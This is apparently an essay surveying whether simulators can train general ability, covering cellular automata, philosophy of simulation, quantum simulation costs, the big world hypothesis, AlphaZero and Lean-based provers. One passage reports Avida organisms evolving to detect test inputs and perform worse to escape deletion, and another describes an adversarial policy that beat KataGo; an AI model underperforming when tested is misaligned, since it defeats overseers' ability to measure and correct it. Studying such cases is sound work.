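Elementary cellular automata are among the simplest simulators. A row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step, and each cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, each 0 or 1, and there are 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

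Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's value, so at each step the row moves one place to the right and every cell flips. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out and the row has moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly and with little epiplexity. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and the result looked like noise. Rule 54 differs from rule 30 in only two of its eight outputs, but on it the networks kept improving as they were given more compute, and epiplexity was high. Its rows contain *gliders*, small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, which a network can learn to recognise. All three programs are tiny and take equally little compute to run. The size of a simulator's rules and the compute needed to run them are therefore poor guides to how much a network can learn from it.

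A network may even need abilities that the program generating its data lacks. In an example that Finzi and colleagues borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to solve the case to predict the name. In their version of this problem, a random table gives the probability that each of eight symbols follows each other symbol. A program uses the table to write a sequence, and the network is given the sequence and the table with some rows removed. The program only has to look up probabilities, but to predict well, the network also has to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The network learned to do both, though the program contains no method of estimation. The agent trained on simulated slot machines also needed to estimate unknown odds from experience when it played a real one, so this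 experiment supports the idea that a simulator can teach a way of learning.

Some of the richness comes from the learner's own limitations. In another test with rule 54, some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows at regular intervals. With little compute, the direct networks did better, by learning more and more about gliders. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because those networks had found the rule and were running it. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon with natural data, where running the basic laws of physics would take more compute than any real observer has.

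There is some evidence that learning from high-epiplexity data helps with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is routine. Recovering the moves from the position is harder, and that format gave higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained in the harder order were much better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues also cite an earlier result that is more relevant to simulators, that training on complex automata such as rule 54 helped more with later tasks than training on the other kinds.

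Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the link on language models. They trained a small model on each of five kinds of text and found that the text's epiplexity correlated strongly with the model's average score on seven tests (r = 0.88), though five data points make this suggestive at best. Selecting text for epiplexity during training raised a larger model's average accuracy from 42.2 to 43.3 per cent, compared with 42.8 for an established selection method. They also rewarded a text generator for raising the epiplexity of a learner's training data, without any external check on the text. The learner improved more than one trained on text from a fixed generator. It gained ability without new evidence from outside, though it had already trained on other data before the experiment.

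None of this contradicts the data processing inequality, because epiplexity is not defined in terms of the world. A Newtonian solar system has plenty of structure, including eclipses, orbital resonances and chaos. A network could learn all of it and still predict an advance of 532 arcseconds for Mercury. However, Grosso and colleagues note that running a simulation turns implicit structure into a form that an observer with limited computing power can use. Before 1859, for example, astronomers had Newton's law and more than a century of timings. Together these contained the evidence that something was wrong with Mercury's predicted orbit, but nobody had done the calculation.

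### Surprise and confoundment

Philosophers of science have debated a similar boundary in terms of surprise. Morgan argues that models can only surprise researchers, while experiments can also confound them, because the two are made of different materials. An economic model consists of mathematics, whereas an economic experiment puts real people into an artificial market.

In 1948, for example, Edward Chamberlin ran a market in a classroom. He gave the participants cards with price limits from a supply-and-demand model and let them bargain in pairs. They made more sales than the theory predicted, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. Simulated traders programmed to follow the theory would have reached the theoretical price. Morgan warns that an experiment can lose its advantage over a simulation if its rules constrain people so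 tightly that they can only behave as the theory predicts. The experimenter may then be surprised but not confounded.

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, objects that simulations, like experiments, can surprise researchers both by showing unexpected behaviour and by containing hidden mechanisms that were there from the start. One of Parke's examples comes from Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that performed better than before. The population adapted anyway, because some of the code had evolved to detect the test's inputs and perform worse on them, and so escaped deletion.

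Nobody had predicted this, but the rules of Avida allowed it. It was an uncomputed consequence of those rules. Parke's main example of a hidden mechanism in a simulation, Sugarscape, is of the same kind. Simulated agents on a grid look for the nearest rich patch of sugar, move there and consume it. Migration and a distribution of wealth emerge, and the model's creator was surprised that such simple local rules were enough to produce them. Parke also points out that modellers do not always know what is in their own programs, because a large team may have written the code or the programming language may hide details that matter. This weakens Morgan's assumption that economists know what went into their models, but not knowing what is in a program doesn't add a missing law to it.

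Biologists believed that genes had fixed positions on the chromosome. While investigating why some maize has mottled patterns, Barbara McClintock discovered that genes can move. A simulator written from the textbooks of the time would have kept every gene in place, however long it ran. Parke uses McClintock's discovery as the perfect example of a hidden mechanism, and concedes that researchers who study material systems are arguably much better placed to find such mechanisms when they work at the level of molecules, atoms or individuals. Parke thereby accepts most of what Morgan's argument requires on the question of missing laws.

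Parke also disputes Morgan's claim that experiments support stronger conclusions about the world because they use the same materials as the world. Parke cites a long-running experiment on evolution, in which Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell in 1988. In three populations the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold. The researchers used this to explain high mutation rates in natural *E. coli* and the closely related *Salmonella*, and the biological similarity matters for that inference. They also saw cell size stay level for 300 generations, jump by more than 25 per cent in the next 100 and level off again. From this they suggested an explanation for sudden changes in the fossil record. That second inference depends on conditions such as a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations, rather than on what the organisms are made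 of, so a simulation with the right conditions might support it as well.

The objection is good, but it concerns how far a result applies once obtained. Parke's best example of a simulation that is as good as an experiment is calculating the bond angles when one atom replaces another in the backbone of DNA. Chemists know enough about bonding that making the substitution in a laboratory would not give a more reliable answer. No relevant law is missing from such a simulation, so the data processing inequality does not make it less informative than the experiment.

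Other philosophers defend simulation by arguing that surprise can come from combining separate parts of existing knowledge as well as from new observations. Some add that a program combining several formal systems, each with its own assumptions, can also confound its builders, who may be unable to explain the result even afterwards. If the systems are consistent with each other, the result is still a consequence of known rules that nobody had computed before. But if they conflict, running them together can show that at least one rule is wrong, as happened when the flat-Earthers' programmed disc collapsed into a ball.

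The history of gravity shows that combining known rules can reveal that a law is missing without settling which law should replace it. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantaneously, while in Einstein's special relativity of 1905 no influence travels faster than light. Physicists could see from theory alone that one of the two had to change. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory in which gravity travels no faster than light. Under that theory, Mercury's orbit would turn backwards by about 7 arcseconds per century relative to Newton's prediction, but astronomers had already measured 43 forwards.

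## Whether a rich enough simulation could stand in for the world

Physicists in 1913 could not have programmed the right law of gravity, because nobody had found it. A defender of simulation can reply that physicists may now have every law that governs everyday matter. A simulator that ran those laws would have no relevant law missing. Most of what chemists and biologists have yet to discover would then be consequences that nobody has computed, which a learner could in principle work out inside the simulator. This reply assumes both that the known laws are complete for everyday matter and that a computer could run them.

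### Deutsch's principle and the known laws

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing conjectured that one universal machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any step-by-step calculation. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) turned this into a principle about nature, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle: a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The system can be any object on which somebody could do an experiment. The simulation is perfect if some program makes the computer give the same results as the system, with the same probabilities, when both are prepared and measured in corresponding ways.

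An ordinary computer cannot do this for the systems of classical physics. A classical ball can be at any point along a continuous line, and there are more such points than there are finite inputs to a computer. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, provided that real systems have a finite number of distinguishable states. There is some reason to think they do. If the accepted thermodynamics of black holes is right, whatever lies inside a closed surface of area A has at most

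N(A) = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG)

distinguishable states, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a ball with a surface of one square metre, about 56 centimetres across, specifying the state of the contents could take up to 10⁶⁹ bits. That is finite, though no engineer could store it.

Deutsch left open whether nature obeys the principle. Nielsen wrote in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (2015) that a proof could probably show only that a simulation can be made as close as one likes, not perfect. Nobody had derived even this version from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knew how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. John Preskill and collaborators had found efficient quantum methods for simulating simpler relatives of the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity. Nielsen thought a proof for the full Standard Model plausible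 within a few years, but was less sure about general relativity.

These gaps hardly matter to someone who wants to simulate a kitchen or a chemistry laboratory. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), the physicist Sean Carroll claims that physicists already have the basic laws behind whatever people encounter without telescopes or particle accelerators, though he says he has no idea how close they are to a theory of everything. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, wrote about the same equations with less enthusiasm. A blog post on their paper, *The theory of everything* (2009), summarises the point that Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and Coulomb's law of the force between electric charges together determine all of chemistry.

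If quantum mechanics fully determines how ordinary matter behaves, then the way a drug molecule binds to a protein follows from equations physicists had by the 1920s, and so does high-temperature superconductivity. In 1986, sixty years after Schrödinger published his equation, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that loses its electrical resistance at a surprisingly high temperature. They had to find it in a laboratory because nobody could calculate what the equation implies for such a material. In principle, a powerful enough computer could have found the effect without a physical experiment.

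### Programs that exist but that nobody has

The principle guarantees only that a suitable program exists. There is also a program that prints every page of next year's newspapers, since a program can contain the text, but nobody can write it today. A program that reproduced Mercury's real orbit existed in this sense in 1859, but Le Verrier could not have identified it without observations. Deutsch points out that a universal computer has infinitely many programs, so no experiment could check that all of them fail to simulate a suspected counterexample to the principle. For the same reason, nobody could find the right program by trying them all unless they had data from the world to test them against.

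Physics may not even have a finite set of rules. Deutsch's principle requires a computer whose rule somebody could write down in full, and *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that physics at the smallest distances meets this condition. At the much larger distances that experiments probe, theories of the known forces appear to need only a limited number of terms. But these theories could have infinitely many more terms whose effects show up only at very short distances, and present evidence doesn't rule them out. An exact copy of the universe would have to include any such terms, but they would make no noticeable difference to how a kettle behaves.

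Known laws also leave out particular facts. A gene of 1,000 letters is one of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰², and chemistry permits practically all of them. Computing the right one by simulating the history of life would require the exact starting state, which is another particular fact. Even from the same starting state, a second run would produce different organisms, because quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for events such as mutations. A perfect simulator might therefore produce thousands of plausible bacteria, but a doctor would still have to take a sample to find out which one has infected a patient.

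### The cost of exactness

Even with the right equations, somebody has to run them. The simplest quantum object has two levels, like the spin of an electron, which can point up or down. To describe n such particles exactly, an ordinary computer stores a complex number, called an *amplitude*, for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of up and down. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the memory grows as follows:

| Particles | Amplitudes | Memory |
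|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes |

Each two-state particle added to a quantum system doubles the number of amplitudes needed to describe it exactly. Describing 300 such particles would require billions of amplitudes for every atom in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a drop of water contains more than 10²¹ molecules.

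Real electrons are harder still to simulate, because they have positions as well as spins. A forum thread titled *It would take a computer bigger than the universe* quotes figures from a textbook by the physicist Xiao-Gang Wen. In the 1980s a workstation with 32 megabytes of memory could solve a system of eleven interacting electrons. Twenty years later, with a hundred times the computing power, the limit was thirteen, so each additional electron multiplied the computing power needed by about ten. This growth applies to exact solutions for systems with no special structure to exploit. Many states found in nature are simpler, and physicists can compress them well.

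A quantum computer avoids the doubling by using quantum objects to represent quantum objects. Fifty two-level particles need about fifty ideal *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits, and 300 particles need about 300, though today's error-prone hardware needs many physical qubits to make one reliable one. This changes how much computation a simulation needs but not, as Nielsen notes, which physical processes a computer can simulate in principle. Measuring fifty qubits returns only fifty bits, not the 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, so a researcher must repeat the run to estimate even one probability. A gram of matter, with something like 10²³ particles, would still take around 10²³ qubits, and an exact simulation of a room might need a computer with as many parts as the room.

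### Coarser rules

Nobody simulates a room particle by particle. *Quantum field theories with many fields* (2026) describes how classical mechanics replaces about 10²³ microscopic variables with 22, apparently one for each ball on a snooker table, plus two cues. Describing each ball's position, velocity and spin separately still takes fewer than 200 numbers. The replacement works because very different microscopic theories produce the same large-scale behaviour, apart from a few constants that have to be measured. Engineers can therefore build a bridge without studying quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. But because large-scale behaviour reveals little about the microscopic details, the true underlying theory is hard to discover.

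Chemists use a different shortcut, called density functional theory. The positions of ten electrons have 30 coordinates, and the full description assigns an amplitude to every combination of positions. On a grid of 100 points per coordinate, this takes 100³⁰, or 10⁶⁰, numbers. Density functional theory instead uses the density of electrons at each point in space, which takes only a million numbers on the same grid. The density is enough in theory to determine the energy, but nobody knows the exact formula that connects them, so chemists use approximate ones, which work well for many substances and badly for others.

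These shortcuts undermine the strongest case for simulation. The claim that no relevant law is missing applies to the exact equations, which nobody can run for more than a handful of particles. A practical simulator runs coarser rules that do not imply everything the exact equations imply. For example, high-temperature superconductivity follows from Schrödinger's equation, although nobody has computed it, but it does not follow from the rules of a physics engine that treats the superconducting ceramic as a rigid block with a weight and a coefficient of friction. Engineers can switch to a finer model for the parts that matter, but they first have to know which parts those are. A learned world model may need even less compute, but it is also an approximation.

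Coarse rules are a much weaker objection to the idea that simulation can train general ability. Someone carrying a sofa upstairs needs to know how heavy objects tip and get stuck, but doesn't need to know the sofa's quantum state. Most everyday tasks depend on such large-scale regularities, and people learned to do them long before anyone knew about atoms.

Chaos is a smaller problem for training than for forecasting. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, cutting the initial error to a thousandth of its size adds only about twenty days of useful prediction. A forecaster has to predict a particular storm, but an agent learning to pilot a ship can train on a simulated storm that drifts away from the real one it was modelled on, as long as it still behaves like a storm. The agent can also correct its course as it goes,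 so it doesn't need to foresee every gust. However, the simulator must get the range of possible storms and their frequencies roughly right. If it leaves out a physical law that makes real waves steeper than any it simulates, the agent will be unprepared for them.

### Estimates for rerunning evolution

Some researchers have used evolution to estimate how much computing power a simulation would need to produce general intelligence. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used insects to estimate roughly how many neurons animals have. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at a time, each with up to a million neurons, which gives up to 10²⁵ neurons to simulate. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail each neuron needs. The leading scientific supercomputers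 perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, used a similar figure as the highest of several benchmarks for the computing needed to train a transformative AI system. Cotra assumed that most animals through history were tiny worms. If 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and each nervous system performs the equivalent of 10⁴ operations per second, a billion years of evolution comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about three million billion years to do that many.

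Both calculations include only the animals' nervous systems, not the world they lived in. How much this omission matters depends on how detailed that world has to be. Suppose each of Cotra's worms lives in a small cube of simulated water, 100 cells along each side, and each cell is updated a thousand times a second, using ten operations per update. Simulating the water then takes 10¹⁰ operations per second, a million times as many as simulating the worm, and the total rises from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ operations. But if the worms could evolve intelligence by playing simulated slot machines, the environment would add almost nothing. The estimates therefore can't be used to determine how rich a simulator has to be, because they are based on the assumption that one requiring little computation is enough.

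The estimates could be too high for other reasons. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Engineers who did aim for it might therefore need far fewer trials. But the estimates could also be far too low. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, the creatures who asked how hard it was to evolve would be on that planet. Its history would then be a very lucky run, and repeating it might take an enormous number of attempts. Language models have since become competent at a wide range of work with a minute fraction of this computing, but they learned from human text, which is itself a product of the history that the estimates cover.

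### The big world hypothesis

Sutton doubts that any simulator could be rich enough, because the world is too big. Khurram Javed presented the underlying idea, the *big world hypothesis*, in a 2023 talk at the University of Alberta, and he and Sutton developed it in a 2024 paper. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Such an agent should hold an approximate solution that suits its present circumstances and revise it as they change.

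A taxi driver might be able to remember only 500 of a city's 50,000 streets and work in a different district each month. The driver would have to learn new streets and forget old ones every month, even if the city's roads never changed. If the driver stopped learning after the first month, they would soon get lost.

By 2026 Sutton and Javed were also applying the idea to simulators. In Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with them, the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so approximations need continual updating. Sutton's favourite example is other people. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he told an MIT audience that even without the physical world, truly modelling other agents would be intractable, because their minds are as complex as one's own. The Next Web's *A Turing Award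 winner says the industry’s fix for running out* quotes a blunter version from the Sequoia interview: "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds".

An agent that tries to model the whole world exactly faces a related difficulty, because the agent is part of the world. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that such an agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that this self-model would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

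These arguments rule out exact copies, but they are weaker against simulators that aim only to teach transferable skills. People get along without an exact model of anybody's brain. Self-play also lets a learner interact with agents as complex as itself, because they are its copies. AlphaZero, for example, always had an opponent as good as itself. But copies of an agent need not behave like people, and an agent that has met only its copies may badly misjudge a customer or a toddler. The Next Web adds that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check the answer regardless of who wrote the question.

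The conclusion about simulators also does not follow directly from the hypothesis, which compares the world with an agent. A simulator can be far smaller than the world and still far larger than the agent that trains in it. The agent will then face the taxi driver's problem inside the simulator too.

### Two requirements for a big simulator

A group from Stanford University and the University of Alberta has tried to build such a simulator on purpose. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, wanted a cheap test for algorithms that have to keep learning, and asked that it have two properties. One is that extra capacity should always pay. They define an agent's capacity c as the amount of information about the past that its memory may hold, and L(c) as the lowest average prediction error that any agent with that capacity can reach. They then require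 that

L(c) = Θ(1/cᵏ)

for some positive k, which means that the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/cᵏ. With k equal to 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth, however large the agent already is. On many existing tests, a large agent soon has almost nothing left to gain.

The other property is that the best possible agent of limited capacity never stops learning. Researchers often force an agent to keep learning by changing the task. In one common test, the agent reads handwritten digits, and the experimenters periodically shuffle the pixels in a new way. Even an agent with unlimited memory would have to learn each new shuffle. Kumar and colleagues prefer an environment more like the taxi driver's city, where an agent that could remember everything would eventually have nothing new to learn, but one with limited memory has to keep replacing what it knows.

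They illustrate this with rule 110, which is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, like rules 30 and 54. It is the only one that anyone has proved can run any computer program. In the experiment, a neural network received the states of 16 cells in a ring of 32 and had to predict those cells up to 16 steps ahead. The hidden cells gradually influenced the visible ones, so longer predictions were harder. On these longer predictions, doubling the size of the network roughly halved its error. Some networks gradually lost the ability to learn, a common problem in this kind of training, and improved when the researchers kept pulling their weights back towards the starting values.

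The experiment is small. Its ring of 32 cells has only about 4.3 billion possible states, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with unlimited memory could work out the dynamics of the whole ring. They argue that, in theory, rule 110 satisfies both requirements on an infinite row of cells, where any finite agent sees only part of the row.

### Agents inside the Game of Life

The networks trained on rule 110 ran outside it. An agent on Frozen Lake also runs outside its environment, and its engineers can easily give it more memory than the lake has states. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the agent is part of the environment, made of the same stuff and subject to the same rules.

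Lewandowski and colleagues use the example of John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an infinite grid of square cells, each live or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live cells among its eight neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. With the right arrangement of live cells, these rules can carry out any computation, so they can also run an agent. The agent is a finite patch of the grid. The cells just outside the patch supply its observations, some cells hold its actions, and the changes inside the patch are its thinking and learning. They prove that such a patch is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a memory, in an environment it can only partly observe, provided that only its observations reach it from outside.

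The patch is finite, so its capacity is too. If it has 20 cells, it can be in about a million states, and if its observations never change, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps. It therefore cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. Finite capacity also limits prediction. The next state of a cell depends on a square of nine cells, its state two steps ahead depends on 25, and its state t steps ahead depends on (2t + 1)². An agent that used a million bits of memory to record the cells around it could predict the central one at most 499 steps ahead, even with no memory set aside for the calculation. A larger agent could predict further ahead, but it would still be smaller than the grid.

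Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that an embedded agent should never stop learning. They measure its ability to adapt by what they call *interactivity*,

I = K(future) − K(future | past),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and "past" and "future" are sequences of the agent's observations and actions. The score is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour easy to predict. They prove that the highest score an agent can reach grows roughly in proportion to its capacity, and that an agent that stops learning scores less than it could.

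The result about learning is narrow because it concerns agents that maximise interactivity, which rewards continual adaptation. An embedded agent with a simpler goal, such as keeping one nearby cell dead, might find a fixed policy that works and never need to learn again. The researchers' experiment had no external environment. A network was trained to produce sequences of actions that a second, continually learning network could predict but a frozen copy of that second network could not. Deep networks made only of linear layers continued to do this, and did better when enlarged, whereas the performance of networks with the more usual nonlinear units collapsed. The researchers used at most four layers, and they suspect that unstable training may explain part of the difference.

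An agent's capacity is limited whatever its goal, and a simulated world can exceed that capacity just as the physical world does. The rules of Conway's Game of Life take three sentences to state, yet no agent inside its infinite grid can exhaust what happens there. The size of the physical world therefore doesn't show by itself that a simulator must run out of things for an agent to learn. A simulation on a real computer has a finite grid and must eventually repeat itself, but a grid of a million cells has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible states, so the repetition need not come soon.

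An agent could keep making discoveries in such a world, but only about Life. It would not come across gravity unless somebody had arranged the cells to simulate it. Since the grid can run any program, some starting arrangement simulates a planet with falling apples, if Deutsch's principle is right, but a designer would need to know the law of gravity already to construct it deliberately. Even a designer who only wanted an interesting place for an agent to learn would have to search for arrangements that keep producing something new, because on a grid of modest size most random ones settle within several thousand steps into motionless blocks and small patterns that blink on and off.

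## Learners in worlds whose rules are exactly known

A computer running the Game of Life is running the game itself, not an imitation of it. The same is true of chess, where a program with the wrong knight's move plays a different game rather than a poor copy of chess. Once every rule is correct, the simulator is missing no laws of the game, and no further facts have to be looked up. A learner can then discover only those consequences of the rules that haven't been computed yet.

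Many worlds have exactly known rules, including board games. In chess, either one side can force a win or both sides can force a draw, and the rules determine which. Nobody has worked out the answer, because there are far too many positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's group finished the calculation for checkers in 2007 and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no computer will ever list them all.

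Formal mathematics is complete in a more limited sense. The axioms and rules of logic settle whether a proof is valid, but they don't always settle whether a statement has a proof.

### Self-play in AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, first described in 2017, is the best-known learner trained entirely in a world whose rules are exactly known. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, was first trained to imitate human games of Go, but AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules, and learned by self-play.

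Its neural network takes a position s and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities p, a guess at which moves are worth considering. The other is a number v between −1 and 1, a guess at whether the player to move will lose or win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero looked ahead 800 times. On each pass it walked down the tree of possible continuations, at every position choosing the move a with the highest value of

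Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average result of trying the move, P is the network's probability for it, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose there are two legal moves and c is 1. The network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4. The search has tried A nine times, with an average result of 0.1, and hasn't tried B. A then scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.28, while B scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the search tries B next. If B does badly, its Q falls and the search goes back to A.

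AlphaZero then played a move, favouring those the search had visited most. When the game ended, the rules gave the result z, which was −1, 0 or 1. Training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a),

where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. (A further small term discouraged large weights.) The network thus learned to predict who would win, and to guess at once what the search had needed 800 passes to find. A better network made the next search better, and the improved search gave the network something better to copy.

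This loop depends on exact rules. The search may look twenty moves ahead, and each simulated move has the same result it would have on a real board. If the transition rule were wrong one time in a hundred, about 18 per cent of twenty-move lines would contain an error, and the network would still learn from those lines.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Science* in 2018, trained at chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, then the strongest chess program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91 per cent of games against the champion program Elmo at shogi, or Japanese chess, and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program, at Go.

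Self-play doesn't find every consequence of the rules, though. In 2023 a group including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned in much the same way. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into encircling a group of stones and then capturing the encircling stones without KataGo seeing the danger. Strong amateurs could copy the trick. The rules allowed it, but KataGo had seldom played that way against itself, so it had hardly any practice defending against it. The shopping assistant that only ever visited Amazon had the same problem. A learner can fail to find evidence even when a complete simulator makes it available.

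### A proof checker as an environment

In mathematics, the equivalent of the chessboard is a proof checker, and the one most used in this research is Lean. Leonardo de Moura wrote its first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

A short proof shows how Lean works as an environment. In Lean, n + 0 = n is true by the definition of addition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof. The learner starts with that one goal and proposes steps, called *tactics*. If it proposes induction on n, Lean replaces the goal with two others. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which is true by definition. The second is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, on the assumption that 0 + k = k. The definition of addition turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, and substituting the assumption gives k + 1. No goals remain, so the proof is complete and the learner gets its reward.

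If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error and leaves the state unchanged. When a proof is finished, a small core program called the *kernel* checks it again from the axioms up, so a bug in a tactic can't let a false theorem through.

Learning in Lean is still harder than learning chess. Every game of chess ends with a result, whereas a learner can make valid steps in Lean forever and prove nothing of interest. Nothing in Lean shows that an approach is hopeless. Lean also has no opponent of equal strength to keep the problems at the right level, so a person or a program has to supply statements that are neither trivial nor out of reach.

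The weak spot is the connection to ordinary mathematics. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians meant. For whole numbers from zero upwards, for example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so "a − b + b = a" is false because 2 − 3 + 3 comes to 3 instead of 2. *Formal Conjectures*, the Reservoir page for a public collection of unproved statements in Lean, warns of such subtle inaccuracies. The collection's maintainers rely on human reviewers to find them and plan to use an AI prover to help.

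Where a trusted formal statement already exists, a program can compare the proved statement with it. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks, closely following Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. A separate program confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

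### AlphaProof

DeepMind combined AlphaZero's method with Lean in AlphaProof, which it described in *Nature* in November 2025. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random play, AlphaProof first trained its network on a large body of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib.

To give AlphaProof problems to practise on, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which produced some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement and AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. It searched for proofs much as AlphaZero searches for moves, with a small penalty for each step to favour short proofs. Unlike a chess player,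 who needs only one good move, a prover that splits a goal into two has to prove both.

On the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after it was given the question. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and similar problems about different objects. If the problem was to prove a statement for every whole number, a variant might cover only even numbers or add an assumption that made the proof easier. AlphaProof then trained on the variants along with the original. Solving easy variants helped it solve harder ones, and sometimes the original. Lean checked every proof, so the network could not learn an invalid argument from a nonsensical variant, though such variants could waste time.

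At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved fully. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. They failed on both combinatorics problems. They also worked under easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each problem it solved using variants, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. In DeepMind's wider tests on past Olympiad problems, using variants raised the share solved from about a third, with a few minutes of computing per problem, to 58 per cent with the largest computing budget.

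The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported that in May 2026 a DeepMind team used AlphaProof Nexus, a later version of AlphaProof, to settle nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, each with a proof in Lean.

### The results of 2026

Other AI systems produced the more famous results of that year. In August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems for about $2,000 of computing. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments first and wrote the Lean versions afterwards. Lean was therefore the verifier for these results, not the environment in which the model searched for them.

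On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger collection. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, most of them produced by a single prompt. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 open problems, and each solution it found took an average of three hours' computing. The company later withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group that had no Lean proofs.

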